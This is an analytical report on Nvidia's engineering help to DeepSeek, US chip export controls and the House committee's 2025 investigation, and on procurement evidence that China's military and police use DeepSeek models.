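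More revealing documents would include code that Nvidia sent to DeepSeek, measurements that Nvidia's engineers made of DeepSeek's training software, or an exchange about a particular fault. One such fault is the H800's loss of precision when it adds up 8-bit products, which DeepSeek had to work around and reported as its own finding. If Nvidia's engineers had pointed out the problem, or had suggested moving the sums to the general-purpose cores, that would have been a substantial contribution to training V3, and the records might show it.

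### The NIM offer

A NIM is a container, a software package that holds a model and everything needed to run it on Nvidia's chips. A company that downloads only a model's parameters has to choose software to run them, adjust that software to its hardware and set up a way for other programs to send requests. A NIM comes with this work done, and Nvidia offers support for NIMs to paying customers.

Moolenaar presents the idea as something Nvidia "even proposed" in its records, but it was also a public product by early 2025. Li (2025), writing for the Chinese technology site TMTPost, reports that Nvidia announced a preview of the DeepSeek-R1 NIM on January 30, ten days after DeepSeek released the model. Nvidia advertised up to 3,872 tokens per second on a single server with eight H200s, or about 484 per chip. In late February it announced further optimizations of R1 for Blackwell, its next generation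 of chips, and claimed that they cut the cost per token to a twentieth of its level on the H100 four weeks earlier. Because that comparison includes the gain from a faster chip as well as better software, it doesn't show how much Nvidia's programmers contributed.

This real engineering work on a DeepSeek model is better documented than the help with training. But it came after DeepSeek had trained R1, and it made the model faster on H200 and Blackwell chips, which Nvidia could not then sell in China. Nvidia didn't need DeepSeek's cooperation, since DeepSeek had released R1 under a licence that lets anyone change and sell it. The work mainly benefited companies outside China that wanted to run R1 on their own servers, and Nvidia, which sold them the chips.

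A NIM made DeepSeek's model easier for large companies to adopt and lent it the reputation of a leading American supplier. Moolenaar objects partly to this, writing that Nvidia made DeepSeek "easier to run, scale, and adopt worldwide." This objection concerns the spread of Chinese models and would apply equally if Nvidia had never helped DeepSeek train anything.

### The experiment with R1 and attention kernels

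In the kernel-writing episode, Nvidia was the one using DeepSeek's work. Its engineers wanted to see whether R1 could write fast code for attention, a step whose computation quadruples when the text doubles in length. Developers also use many variants of attention, and writing an efficient kernel for each takes even experienced programmers a long time.

NVIDIA describes the setup as a loop. An engineer prompted R1 for a particular kernel, and R1 wrote a first version. A verifier program running on an H100 analysed the code and wrote a new prompt from the analysis, and R1 wrote another version. The engineers let this continue for a fixed time and found that 15 minutes produced an improved attention kernel.

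The engineers tested the method on KernelBench, a set of programming problems from Stanford University. R1 produced numerically correct kernels for all the first-level problems and 96% of the second-level ones. These figures do not measure how fast the kernels ran. The engineers wrote that some of the kernels beat ones optimized by skilled programmers, but that the method needed more work to give good results consistently.

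The phrase "without explicit programming" somewhat understates how much people did. The post's sample prompt includes an instruction for R1 to multiply one term by 1.44269504, a constant that converts powers of *e* into powers of two, which GPUs calculate faster. Whoever wrote it already understood a good deal about efficient attention kernels.

*DeepSeek-R1 Enhances GPU Kernel Generation with Inference Time Scaling* (Pinkston, 2025) summarized the post for a news site in mid-February 2025, so the post was public by then. The post's wording differs slightly from Moolenaar's quotation. It has "automatically generate" where he has "automatically generating", and "without any explicit programming" where he leaves out "any". Moolenaar may have quoted an internal summary of the experiment or an earlier draft of the post. He attributes the words to "NVIDIA's own materials", which could mean either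 a private record or a public page.

Moolenaar concludes that the experiment was "further embedding PRC-origin models into NVIDIA's development pipeline." This goes further than the post, which describes early research and does not mention using R1's kernels in Nvidia's products or helping DeepSeek. At most, the experiment suggests that Nvidia's engineers found DeepSeek's model useful within weeks of its release.

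### What Nvidia's developer engineers usually do

Nvidia has long employed engineers to make other companies' software run well on its chips. It calls many of them developer technology engineers, or DevTech, and Moolenaar's "technology development personnel" probably refers to this group. They work with research labs, cloud companies and software firms, including some in China. Nvidia benefits because a customer whose programs run fast on its chips has less reason to buy another company's.

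The engineers typically start by running the customer's program with tools that record what each part of the chip is doing from moment to moment, and look for places where it is idle. The cause may be a kernel that reads the same data from memory twice, or a transfer between servers that starts later than it could. They may then rewrite the kernel, recommend different settings or point the customer to a function in one of Nvidia's libraries, the collections of ready-made code it supplies with its chips. If the library is at fault, they report the problem to the colleagues who maintain it, and the fix usually reaches every user in a later version.

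Moolenaar himself described what DeepSeek got as "standard technical support", a term that can cover anything from forwarding a manual to months of joint programming. Customers with large clusters and unusual software tend to get more of it than most. DeepSeek's cluster was modest by the standards of American labs, but its software was very unusual, and its engineers were using the chips in ways Nvidia could learn from.

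Nvidia told the committee that the relationship served to "improve NVIDIA's products" as well as to attract developers. DeepSeek's papers give some idea of what Nvidia could learn. Zhao and colleagues end by calling their recommendations a "roadmap" for the next generation of AI hardware, and much of their advice concerns weaknesses they had found in Nvidia's chips. Early access to new models also helps a chip company by letting it prepare its software before the public release. DeepSeek later refused Nvidia such access for a new model.

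### Public traces of joint work

Some of DeepSeek's software is public, so outsiders can look for signs of Nvidia's involvement. The most relevant piece is DeepEP, which DeepSeek released in February 2025. This library sends tokens to their experts and brings back the results, the same part of training that V3's communication kernels handle.

DeepEP relies on NVSHMEM, an Nvidia library that lets a GPU write directly into the memory of a GPU in another server. Normally, the server's main processor has to instruct the network card to send the data, which delays every message. With NVSHMEM, the GPU can give that instruction itself. Avoiding the delay matters for a mixture of experts, where the chips exchange many small messages. Zhao and colleagues cite two papers on the underlying technique by Elena Agostini and two Nvidia engineers, Davide Rossetti and Sreeram Potluri.

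Nvidia's software therefore helped DeepSeek in an important way. But any developer could download NVSHMEM and read those papers, so DeepSeek's use of them does not show that Nvidia gave it special help. DeepSeek also had to modify NVSHMEM, and it published the changes with DeepEP. The installation notes included a notice that Nvidia neither sponsored nor supported the project. Such notices are partly a legal formality, and this one doesn't rule out informal advice.

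One detail in the notes suggests that DeepSeek worked out at least some things without Nvidia. Its engineers had found that a certain PTX instruction could read data faster when used in a way the documentation does not cover. They warned that the behaviour was officially undefined, and relied on their own tests to show that the results were correct on chips of the H800's generation. Programmers who could ask the chip's designers would have less need for such tests. Since this is only one instruction, it is weak evidence about the rest of the code.

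Cooperation was easier to see after the release. Nvidia's engineers contributed code to DeepEP during 2025, and later versions of NVSHMEM worked with DeepEP without DeepSeek's modifications. These contributions came after V3, so they cannot have saved any of its GPU hours, but they show that Nvidia's engineers were willing and able to improve DeepSeek's communication code. Some of them could plausibly have done so privately a few months earlier.

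The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* credits DeepSeek's own staff. It says the company trained V3 with HAI-LLM, a framework "crafted by our engineers from the ground up", and lists the 8-bit training method and the overlap of communication with computation among DeepSeek's main contributions. Companies often leave a supplier's help out of technical papers, and a Chinese lab using restricted American chips had an obvious reason to do so. But HAI-LLM was not simply Nvidia's standard training software under another name, and DeepSeek had already written such systems for its earlier clusters.

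Most likely, DeepSeek designed the training system and Nvidia's engineers helped make parts of it faster. We can't tell how much faster from public information. If the engineers supplied the entire overlap of communication and computation, they might account for the 40% to 60% cut in GPU hours estimated above for that technique. If they improved a few kernels that DeepSeek had already written, the saving could be a few per cent.

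### Whether the help needed a licence

Moolenaar does not claim that Nvidia broke any rule. On the facts he gives, the help probably did not need a licence, though that depends on what Nvidia shared, with whom, and what it knew about the purpose.

The rules define controlled "technology" by its connection to a controlled item. Plans for designing or manufacturing an H800 would clearly qualify. Advice on scheduling a training program that runs on H800s is much less closely connected to the chip, and the definition of technology for the "use" of a product is narrow, covering activities such as installation, maintenance and repair taken together. The rules also exclude published information, which would include public manuals, papers and open-source code. If Nvidia gave DeepSeek confidential details of how the H800 works, it would be less clear whether that help was controlled. The unpublished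 records might show whether Nvidia shared such details.

BIS also keeps an Entity List of foreign organizations that need a licence to receive even ordinary American products and technology. Moolenaar himself says DeepSeek was not on any such list when Nvidia worked with it.

Another rule restricts Americans from supporting weapons of mass destruction, or military intelligence bodies in China and some other countries, even if they supply no controlled items. On May 13, 2025, at the end of the period the records cover, BIS warned that helping to train an AI model could fall under this rule if the American knew the model was meant for such a use. Helping a Chinese company train a model was therefore not forbidden in itself. By Moolenaar's account, nothing public identified DeepSeek as a military contractor at the time, so Nvidia would have needed private information to know of such a use.

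Military intelligence is also a much narrower category than the armed forces. A PLA hospital that runs DeepSeek's model would not normally fall within it. In July 2024, BIS proposed extending the restriction to support for foreign armed forces more generally, but it had not adopted the proposal by May 2025. Even the wider restriction would have applied only if Nvidia knew of the military purpose.

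The origin of the chips could also matter, because American rules forbid servicing a product that one knows was exported illegally. The H800s that DeepSeek bought before October 2023 were legal, but Moolenaar also alleges that DeepSeek runs on restricted chips. Nvidia could have broken the law if some of those chips had reached China illegally and its engineers had knowingly worked on them, but Moolenaar does not accuse them of that.

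The 2023 rule stopped Nvidia from shipping more H800s to DeepSeek without a licence, but it did not generally stop Nvidia's engineers from helping DeepSeek use its existing H800s more efficiently. This gap suited both companies, and Moolenaar has good grounds for writing that such help could weaken the effect of the chip controls. Closing the gap would require a rule on technical services, but his letter asks Lutnick for stricter conditions on the sale of new chips.

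## The House committee's investigation of DeepSeek and Nvidia in 2025

The Select Committee obtained Nvidia's records during an investigation that was mainly about smuggling. It suspected that DeepSeek had got restricted chips through Singapore. In April 2025 it asked Nvidia for sales data and for the company's communications with DeepSeek, and Moolenaar later learned of the technical support from the documents Nvidia handed over.

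### R1 and the argument over export controls

DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025, the day of President Trump's second inauguration. Within a week its app had overtaken ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store, according to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a study from the Washington think tank CSIS. On January 27, Nvidia's shares fell 16.86%. The company lost $589 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss by any company until then, according to Investing.com's *Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns* (2025). Investors worried that technology companies would buy fewer chips if a good model needed so few. Nvidia praised R1 that day as an "excellent AI advancement".

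People in Washington argued over what R1 meant for export controls. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) suggested that the controls might be speeding up China's progress. It reasoned that Chinese engineers who couldn't buy unlimited computing power had learned to use it efficiently, and that once China made its own advanced chips, it would have both the efficiency and the hardware.

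Others answered that the controls had barely begun to work. The Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek's success reinforces the case for export controls* said they had "not yet had an opportunity to fully bite". RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) pointed out that DeepSeek had 10,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips from before the controls, and had trained V3 on H800s, which were sold through a loophole that the government had since closed. According to CSIS, US officials had expected Nvidia to need years to design a chip that met the 2022 rule. Instead, Nvidia blew tiny fuses on finished A100s to slow their links to other chips, and sold the result to China as the A800. Former officials told CSIS that they knew by December 2022 that the rule wasn't working as intended, but the government didn't change it until October 2023.

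The dates support this second view, at least for V3. Scarcity also explains less of DeepSeek's efficiency than it seems to, because most of V3's saving came from its sparse design, which saves money on any chip. RAND adds that if scarcity were such an advantage, poorly equipped startups would lead the field, rather than companies that had spent over $500 million on chips. Still, almost any failing policy can be defended by saying it needs more time. The Brookings commentary was also right about two gaps that time alone would not close: the black market in chips and the rental of chips abroad.

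The House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) took the second view. On January 29, Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, wrote to National Security Adviser Michael Waltz that they "respectfully reject" the argument that R1 proved the controls ineffective. They quoted DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who had called the "embargo on high-end chips" a major obstacle. They asked the White House to consider controlling the H20, to stop federal agencies from buying systems based on Chinese models, and to tighten controls on shipments through countries such as Singapore.

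### The charges in *DeepSeek Unmasked*

On April 16, 2025, the House Select Committee on the CCP published *DeepSeek Unmasked*, a bipartisan report of 11 pages plus endnotes. It accused DeepSeek of sending Americans' data to China, censoring its answers, copying American models and using restricted chips. The evidence is much stronger for some of these charges than for others.

DeepSeek sends user data to China, as it discloses in its privacy policy, and Chinese law can compel companies to share data with the state. The committee also connected DeepSeek to China Mobile, a state-owned telecommunications company that the Pentagon lists as a Chinese military company. Feroot Security, a Canadian firm, had found code pointing to China Mobile's systems in the login page of DeepSeek's website. Two academic experts confirmed this for the Associated Press (Tau, 2025, *Researchers link DeepSeek’s chatbot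 to Chinese Mobile*). But neither they nor Feroot saw any data go to China Mobile when they tested logins in North America. The committee conceded in the body of the report that the extent of transmission "remains unconfirmed", but omitted this caveat from the summary. The charge also covers only DeepSeek's own website and app, because a company that runs the open-weight model on its own machines sends no data to DeepSeek.

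The evidence of censorship is solid, but the committee overstated it in public. It wrote that DeepSeek alters or suppresses answers on politically sensitive topics in 85% of cases. The figure comes from *1,156 Questions Censored by DeepSeek*, by Webster, co-founder of the software company Promptfoo. Webster wrote questions on subjects such as Taiwanese independence, used AI to generate more, and put all 1,360 to R1, which gave a stock refusal to about 85% of them. The committee's press release, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), changed this to "more than 85% of DeepSeek's responses", which wrongly implied that the model censored most of what it wrote. Webster also found the censorship crude and easy to get around, and guessed that DeepSeek had done the minimum that Chinese rules required, whereas the committee called it "a calculated effort"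 to expand China's control over global information.

The charge of copying concerns distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's answers. The committee judged it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had done this with American models, using aliases and dozens of purchased accounts. Its main published evidence is a statement from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, that DeepSeek employees had got around its safeguards to extract its models' reasoning, and had used its models to grade answers and filter training data. OpenAI can check this against its own account logs, but it is also a competitor, and the committee did not publish the logs. OpenAI also observed that R1's phrasing resembles that of its own models. This is weaker evidence, because by 2025 the web was full of ChatGPT text that any developer might have collected. The committee called the copying "unlawful", but the rule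 it cited was OpenAI's terms of use, which forbid customers to use its output to build competing models. Breaking those terms is a breach of contract but not necessarily theft.

### The estimate of 60,000 chips

The committee based its charge about chips on a January estimate by SemiAnalysis that DeepSeek had at least 60,000 Nvidia processors. The committee wrote that DeepSeek "reportedly utilizes tens of thousands of chips that are currently restricted". This was accurate on April 16 only because the government had restricted the H20 a week earlier. DeepSeek could legally have bought most of the chips in the estimate.

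| Chip | Estimated number | Could a Chinese company buy it without a licence? |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 10,000 | Yes, until the 2022 controls; High-Flyer invested in its 10,000 in 2021 |
| H800 | 10,000 | Yes, until October 2023 |
| H20 | 30,000 | Yes, until April 9, 2025 |
| H100 | 10,000 | No |

Only the H100s, a sixth of the total, suggest a violation. SemiAnalysis wrote that it "believed" DeepSeek had "access to" them, which could include chips rented abroad, though it also said DeepSeek mostly ran its own data centres. CSIS notes that DeepSeek would have had good reason to hide any H100s, because disclosing them would mean admitting to a breach of US law. DeepSeek's silence about them therefore doesn't show whether it had any.

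DeepSeek's later disclosures support parts of the estimate. The company acknowledged owning A100s and reported training R1 on 512 H800s, according to TechSpot's *In rare disclosure, DeepSeek claims R1 model training cost just $294K*. The committee, however, described DeepSeek in its press release as "reportedly developed using over 60,000 Nvidia chips", without accounting for the chips' other uses, such as High-Flyer's trading.

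### The Singapore case

The committee's other evidence of smuggling came from Singapore, where prosecutors charged three men with fraud in late February 2025. Reuters' *Singapore prosecutors say US server fraud case involves $390 million of transactions* (2025) reported that prosecutors accused the men of deceiving the American manufacturers Dell and Super Micro about where their servers would end up. The men's companies had supplied the servers to Malaysia.

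Singapore charged the three with fraud, and local media linked the case to DeepSeek, according to The Star's *Three charged with fraud that media linked to Nvidia chips* (2025). In *DeepSeek Unmasked*, however, the committee wrote that Singapore had charged them in connection with "the illegal export of advanced Nvidia chips to DeepSeek", although its own endnote cites a Reuters article with nearly the same headline as The Star's. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, repeated the committee's claim when it described the grounds for the Nvidia investigation.

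The case has since grown but has not reached a verdict. In July 2026, prosecutors charged four companies, and Chua (2026) reported in *Nvidia chips case* that the servers may have contained Nvidia chips. Alan Wei, one of the original three defendants, and three of the companies are contesting the charges, according to Alkhatib (2026) in *Nvidia chips case*. On November 13, prosecutors brought 41 charges against a fifth person over 917 servers, as AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026) reported. The alleged crime is still lying to suppliers about who would use the servers, and no court has found that any of the servers went to DeepSeek.

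The committee also pointed to Nvidia's accounts. Singapore's share of the company's revenue had risen from under 5% in early 2022 to 22% in one quarter of 2024, yet less than 2% of revenue came from chips that Nvidia shipped there. The committee thought Chinese customers might be diverting the rest. Nvidia answered that the larger figure is based on billing addresses, often those of American customers' subsidiaries, and that the chips went to places such as the United States and Taiwan. The gap fits Nvidia's explanation at least as well, because chips that never enter Singapore can't be smuggled out of it. But substantial smuggling through Singapore could still be possible, since 2% of Nvidia's revenue of about $130 billion that year is $2.6 billion, more than six times the value of the transactions in the fraud case.

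### The request for Nvidia's records

On the day of the report, Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi wrote to Nvidia asking for a list of every customer in China and ten Southeast Asian countries that had bought more than 499 AI chips since 2020. The list was to include the types and numbers of chips, the dates and the stated final destination. They also asked for all communications between Nvidia and DeepSeek or related entities, and any contracts with Chinese organizations under US restrictions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lawmakers demand answers from Nvidia over suspected GPU diversions to China*. Claims Journal reported a deadline of April 30.

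Nvidia replied publicly that it follows the government's directions "to the letter", and that if the government disapproved of its exports, "it would instruct us". This defence covers selling a chip just below a legal limit, and it would also cover helping a customer use that chip, since no rule generally forbade such help.

*DeepSeek Unmasked* does not mention any technical support from Nvidia. Its closest reference is a recommendation that chipmakers report the end users of their products to BIS, "including servicing support contracts". The committee therefore seems to have found evidence of Nvidia's support in the communications it requested without having looked for it. Neither side has said when Nvidia delivered the documents. Bloomberg dated the latest communications to May 2025, so Nvidia must have handed over at least some of them after the original deadline.

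### The H20 ban and its reversal

On April 15, while the committee was finishing its report, a member of the Senate Banking Committee (2025) complained to Lutnick about reports that his department had shelved its plan to restrict the H20 chip after Jensen Huang attended a $1-million-a-head dinner with Trump. The government had already told Nvidia on April 9 that the chip needed a licence, a decision Nvidia expected to cost it up to $5.5 billion that quarter.

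The ban came a week before the Select Committee's report, although the committee's leaders had asked for such a control in January. In a press release, *Moolenaar Warns Against Undermining U.S. AI Advantage in Nvidia-China Review* (2025), the committee later said that the ban "closely followed" its report, suggesting that its work had prompted the ban.

The government reversed itself three months later. On July 14, Nvidia announced that it was applying to sell the H20 in China again, after the administration assured the company it would grant the licences, according to The Hill. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, hinted that the decision was part of the trade talks with China and argued that H20 sales would hold back Huawei, the leading Chinese maker of AI chips, according to Wccftech.

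Moolenaar objected in a letter to Lutnick, which the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) released on July 18. He wrote that the April report had "detailed" how H20s "directly enabled" the development of R1. The report had only listed H20s among the chips DeepSeek was estimated to have and recommended controlling them. Moolenaar's claim about R1 is plausible, since training a reasoning model involves generating many answers, which the H20 does well. But DeepSeek says it trained R1 on H800s, and he offered no evidence against that.

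Moolenaar's main argument was better. He said the H20, which its defenders considered weak compared with Nvidia's best chips, should be compared with what Chinese companies could make in quantity. A Commerce official had estimated that Huawei could produce about 200,000 advanced chips in 2025. Moolenaar proposed replacing fixed limits with a "floating technical benchmark", which would allow exports of chips only slightly better than current Chinese ones and would rise as those improved. This would let Nvidia keep some of the Chinese market without giving its customers there much that they couldn't get at home.

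Whether the H20 would have passed Moolenaar's test depends on the measure. Huawei's Ascend 910C, the best Chinese chip, reportedly performs 800 trillion 16-bit operations per second, against 148 trillion for the H20, so the H20 would have passed on arithmetic speed. But the H20 reads memory faster, at about 4 terabytes per second against a reported 3.2 for the 910C, and memory speed matters more for running models.

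A limit on each chip's performance also doesn't restrict how many chips are sold. SemiAnalysis estimated that Nvidia had made over a million chips for China in nine months. A million H20s would have roughly the same total computing power as Huawei's entire estimated output for 2025, even if every Huawei chip were a 910C, and about six times the total memory bandwidth. Moolenaar seems to have recognized this problem, since he wrote of Chinese chips available "at a relevant scale", but he did not propose a cap on sales.

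Krishnamoorthi did not sign this letter. Later in July, he and Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, sent Lutnick their own letter, which attacked the administration for using export controls "as leverage in commercial negotiations", according to the Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP. Moolenaar, a Republican like the president, had avoided that criticism.

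Moolenaar asked Lutnick for a briefing by August 8 on eight subjects, including how the department would keep the PLA from benefiting from H20s and any pending application to export "technology, goods, or services" that support the training of advanced AI models. The second description was broad enough to include the kind of help Nvidia had given DeepSeek, but Moolenaar did not mention that help. It is not known whether the committee had Nvidia's records by then.

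## Evidence that China's military and police use DeepSeek models

Reports that the PLA was using DeepSeek first appeared about four months before Moolenaar asked Lutnick, in July 2025, how the Commerce Department would keep the PLA from benefiting from H20s. Researchers, journalists and congressional committees have since found many more PLA documents that name DeepSeek's models. These documents leave little doubt that parts of the PLA run the models and that other parts want them for intelligence, command and cyber work. They contain far less evidence about how well such systems perform, and almost none about whether DeepSeek itself has helped the PLA.

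### Hospitals and evacuation plans, March 2025

The South China Morning Post reported on March 23, 2025, that the PLA had begun using DeepSeek's models for non-combat tasks. Moolenaar's letter relies on a short summary of that report, FDD's *China's Military Reportedly Deploys DeepSeek AI for Non-Combat Duties* (2025). Hospitals under the Central Theatre Command, which is responsible for defending Beijing, had used DeepSeek to suggest treatment plans to military doctors. The Nanjing National Defense Mobilization Office, which prepares civilian resources for war and emergencies, had issued a manual on using it to plan evacuations.

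FDD added no evidence of its own, but the hospital claim came from the PLA command itself and remains one of the few public accounts of actual use. Chinese institutions had some reason to exaggerate at the time because the Communist Party was heavily promoting DeepSeek. Still, the claim that a chatbot suggests treatments to doctors is modest, and such use would not require a special military version of the model.

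In February 2025, the Chinese state newspaper Guangming Daily described DeepSeek as having "an increasingly crucial role" in "intelligentization", the Chinese military's term for building AI into its forces. Other state outlets suggested that it could help commanders follow a battle and make decisions faster. These articles described hopes, and the Foundation for Defense of Democracies wrote that battlefield deployment "may be a distant ambition".

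### A State Department official's claims, June 2025

Reuters reported a much more serious allegation on June 23, 2025, in an article that the Indian broadcaster NDTV carried under the title *DeepSeek Aids China's Military And Evaded Export Controls*. A senior State Department official, speaking anonymously, said that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations. The official said this support went "above and beyond open-source access" to the models and included technology services for PLA research institutions. According to the official, procurement records of the PLA and the Chinese defence industry mentioned DeepSeek more than 150 times.

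The official did not name a research institution, describe a service or give a date, and Reuters could not verify the procurement data. The 150 mentions do little to support the allegation about DeepSeek's conduct, because a PLA contractor can install an open-weight model without contacting its developer. American intelligence agencies may well have evidence that never appears in public records.

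### The Jamestown study, October 2025

The most detailed study of 2025 was *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, by Sunny Cheung and Kai-shing Lau of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank that follows Chinese military writing. They drew on notices from the PLA's procurement website and articles by Chinese military and police researchers. Over six months, they found "dozens of distinct procurement documents" that specified tools based on DeepSeek's models.

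Cheung and Lau do not give DeepSeek's share of the PLA's AI purchases, which would reveal more about its importance than its share of all notices. The dozens of notices are a tiny fraction of the roughly 4.5 million the website publishes in six months (around 25,000 a day), but an army mostly buys things other than AI.

Private companies won most of the contracts for DeepSeek-based tools. One of the biggest winners was Shanxi 100 Trust, a computer maker eligible for classified work, whose machines mainly use Huawei's processors and AI chips. Its defence contracts are all for AI hardware and are worth tens of millions of renminbi (ten million renminbi is about $1.4 million). In this case, the PLA paid for the computers, and the software was free to download.

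The military researchers were often enthusiastic about DeepSeek. Researchers at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology wrote that its design cuts the energy used in training by about 40% compared with GPT-4-class models. Another paper estimated that DeepSeek was about one-eighth the size of GPT-4 and concluded that it could run on drones. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's size or energy use, so neither comparison can be based on direct measurement. The conclusion about drones is also wrong for the full V3, which needs a server to hold its parameters in memory. Only much smaller models could run on a drone.

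Other PLA writers had doubts. Experts at the Army Artillery and Air Defense Academy considered R1 too large for small vehicles and recommended V3 as a more compact alternative, although the two models are the same size. They may have confused V3 with one of DeepSeek's smaller models. They also warned of "over-aggressive target assignments". Defence research institutes reported irregular delays, results they could not reproduce on a strained network, and tests too small to support firm conclusions. Some analysts worried that an enemy could study or manipulate software that anyone can download.

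In a May 2025 Chinese news interview that Cheung and Lau cite, a senior figure at the Shenyang Aircraft Design Institute said his team was using DeepSeek and praised its potential for aeronautical research. He had worked on the J-15 and J-35 fighters, and his institute belongs to AVIC, the state aircraft manufacturer. The team's work is clearly military, although using DeepSeek for research is different from installing it in a fighter.

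Cheung and Lau concluded that adoption "remains nascent". Moolenaar was more definite, writing that the procurement records in their study "confirm" that the PLA is integrating DeepSeek's systems directly into military capabilities.

### Reuters' own search

Reuters received the Jamestown study before publication and searched Chinese tenders and patents itself. It found about a dozen tenders that year in which PLA-affiliated bodies named DeepSeek, according to Taiwan News. NDTV's *Robot Dogs, AI Drone Swarms*, another reprint of the Reuters report, notes that Cheung analysed several hundred tenders and that Reuters could not verify all of them.

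The counts from Reuters, Jamestown and the State Department official do not necessarily conflict, because they measure different things. Reuters counted a dozen tenders, and its figure is the only one from journalists who found and examined the tenders independently. For Jamestown, Cheung and Lau counted dozens of documents over six months. The official included the defence industry and counted 150 mentions, several of which could come from a single document.

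The headlines overstated the evidence. Army Recognition's *Chinese army adopts DeepSeek to integrate AI into battlefield operations* describes the PLA as "standardizing on DeepSeek", but its main example of hardware is an autonomous support vehicle demonstrated by Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, which does not show that the army bought it. Taiwan News wrote that China had been using DeepSeek to develop autonomous weapons, and listed packs of robot dogs and swarms of drones that track targets. The evidence for such projects was mostly patents and tenders, which describe what somebody has invented or wants to buy.

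### Procurement records published in 2026

*The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, published in April 2026 by CSET researchers McFaul and Bresnick, gave the first detailed descriptions of what particular PLA units had asked for. It draws on thousands of AI-related procurement documents from the previous three years. In August 2025, for example, a PLA unit requested a DeepSeek system for translation, extracting key information, writing documents, analysing flight paths and comparing images. Another document called for a DeepSeek-based system to command a cluster of unmanned vehicles, and a third for a DeepSeek model to support "psychological attack" and propaganda.

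In March 2025, a military unit in Anhui Province made the request most directly related to attacking other countries' computers. It asked for a cyber range, a closed network on which soldiers practise attack and defence. The range had to work with "DeepSeek and other large models" and offer "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration", meaning AI-assisted break-ins.

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee published further records in a joint report on November 20, 2026. The report is mostly about American companies' use of Chinese models, but it also covers PLA purchases, which IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) summarizes. In January 2026 the PLA sought servers for a command information system that would support development with DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen. In May it asked for comments on a project to build software and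 AI agents with four Chinese model families, all running on an internal network without internet access. A July 2 notice called for DeepSeek or Qwen to help write medical records, check their quality and assist with clinical decisions.

A July 10 notice specified DeepSeek for a cyber range with "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration", the same phrases used in the Anhui request. The two notices may belong to the same project. If so, they should count as one system, which the PLA was still trying to buy months after it first asked. The committees did not identify any live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek, but their report has a classified annex, so they may know more than they published.

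### Why a tender does not prove a working system

A military purchase typically has several stages. The buyer may first ask for comments on a draft specification, as the PLA did in May 2026. It then invites bids by publishing a tender, also called a request for proposals. The winning company signs a contract, builds the system and hands it over for testing. Soldiers start using it for real work only after testing, if at all. A project can fail because too few companies bid, the money runs out or the system doesn't work.

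The model can also change between the procurement notice and delivery. A contractor has some freedom if the specification lists "DeepSeek and other large models", and a request for "DeepSeek or Qwen" may produce a system with no DeepSeek model in it. A better open-weight model may also be available by the time the contractor delivers. Counts of notices can exaggerate the number of projects, since a single purchase may produce a tender, a correction, a second tender and an announcement of the winner.

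Procurement records could also understate the PLA's use of DeepSeek, missing both the most sensitive cases and the most ordinary ones. The PLA is unlikely to advertise its most secret purchases on a public website, and a unit that downloads a model onto computers it already owns has nothing to buy.

The table sorts the published examples by kind of use and gives the furthest stage that the evidence supports.

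| Use | Examples | Furthest stage in public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Medical work | Treatment suggestions in PLA hospitals (FDD); medical records (IANS) | Deployment, by the PLA's own account |
| Planning | Manual for evacuation plans in Nanjing (FDD) | Instructions to staff |
| Intelligence analysis | Translation, flight paths and image comparison (McFaul and Bresnick) | Tender |
| Command | Unmanned vehicle cluster (McFaul and Bresnick); command information system (IANS) | Tender |
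| Cyber and propaganda | Cyber range; "psychological attack" system (McFaul and Bresnick) | Tender |
| Weapons design | Research at the Shenyang institute (Cheung and Lau) | Use, by a designer's own account |
| Weapons and vehicles | Norinco's support vehicle (Army Recognition) | Demonstration by the maker |
| Policing | Incident reports and case data (Cheung and Lau) | Pilot |

The evidence of actual use is strongest for the lowest-stakes tasks. Secrecy may partly explain this, because a missile unit can't publicize its new software the way a hospital can. But any large organization would probably also spend the first year or two of a new technology trying it on paperwork before trusting it with anything dangerous.

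### Police and surveillance

The public evidence about the police is thinner and comes mostly from articles in Chinese policing and security journals that Cheung and Lau collected. According to these articles, police forces are testing DeepSeek to combine case information, write incident reports and advise officers on the street. Some authors want to use it to find emerging trouble spots from data on traffic, online behaviour and population. An article in a Guangzhou police college's journal treats it as an instrument of "stability maintenance", the Party's term for preventing unrest.

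Cheung and Lau write that most of these applications are still pilots and that police mostly use DeepSeek to draft documents. The claim about drafting is plausible, but the only work they cite there is Minxin Pei's *The Sentinel State*, a 2024 book on Chinese surveillance. The book can support their point that Chinese policing depends on large numbers of people, but it came out before DeepSeek released V3, so it cannot show how police use that model.

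They also write that police are embedding DeepSeek in video systems to analyse faces, vehicles and crowds. V3 and R1 process only text, so another model has to recognize the faces, and China's police had facial recognition long before DeepSeek existed. DeepSeek could then turn an officer's question into a database search, or summarize what the cameras recorded. This would still matter for surveillance, because plain-language search is very useful to police who collect more footage than they can watch.

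### Whether DeepSeek works for the PLA

The examples above make it very likely that PLA institutions use DeepSeek's open-weight models. The public evidence that the company itself works for the PLA is much weaker. The purchases in the joint House report include projects for isolated networks, where DeepSeek would not receive soldiers' questions. American companies use Chinese models in the same way. Airbnb told the House investigators that it ran modified Qwen models on computers in the United States and had neither paid a Chinese developer nor signed an agreement with one.

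DeepSeek's licences don't show whether the PLA uses its models, either. The licence it published with V3 in December 2024 prohibited military use. A month later, it released R1 under the standard MIT licence, which has no such ban. The change removed a legal obstacle for the PLA, though the ban may never have had much effect, and many developers choose the MIT licence simply because companies prefer it.

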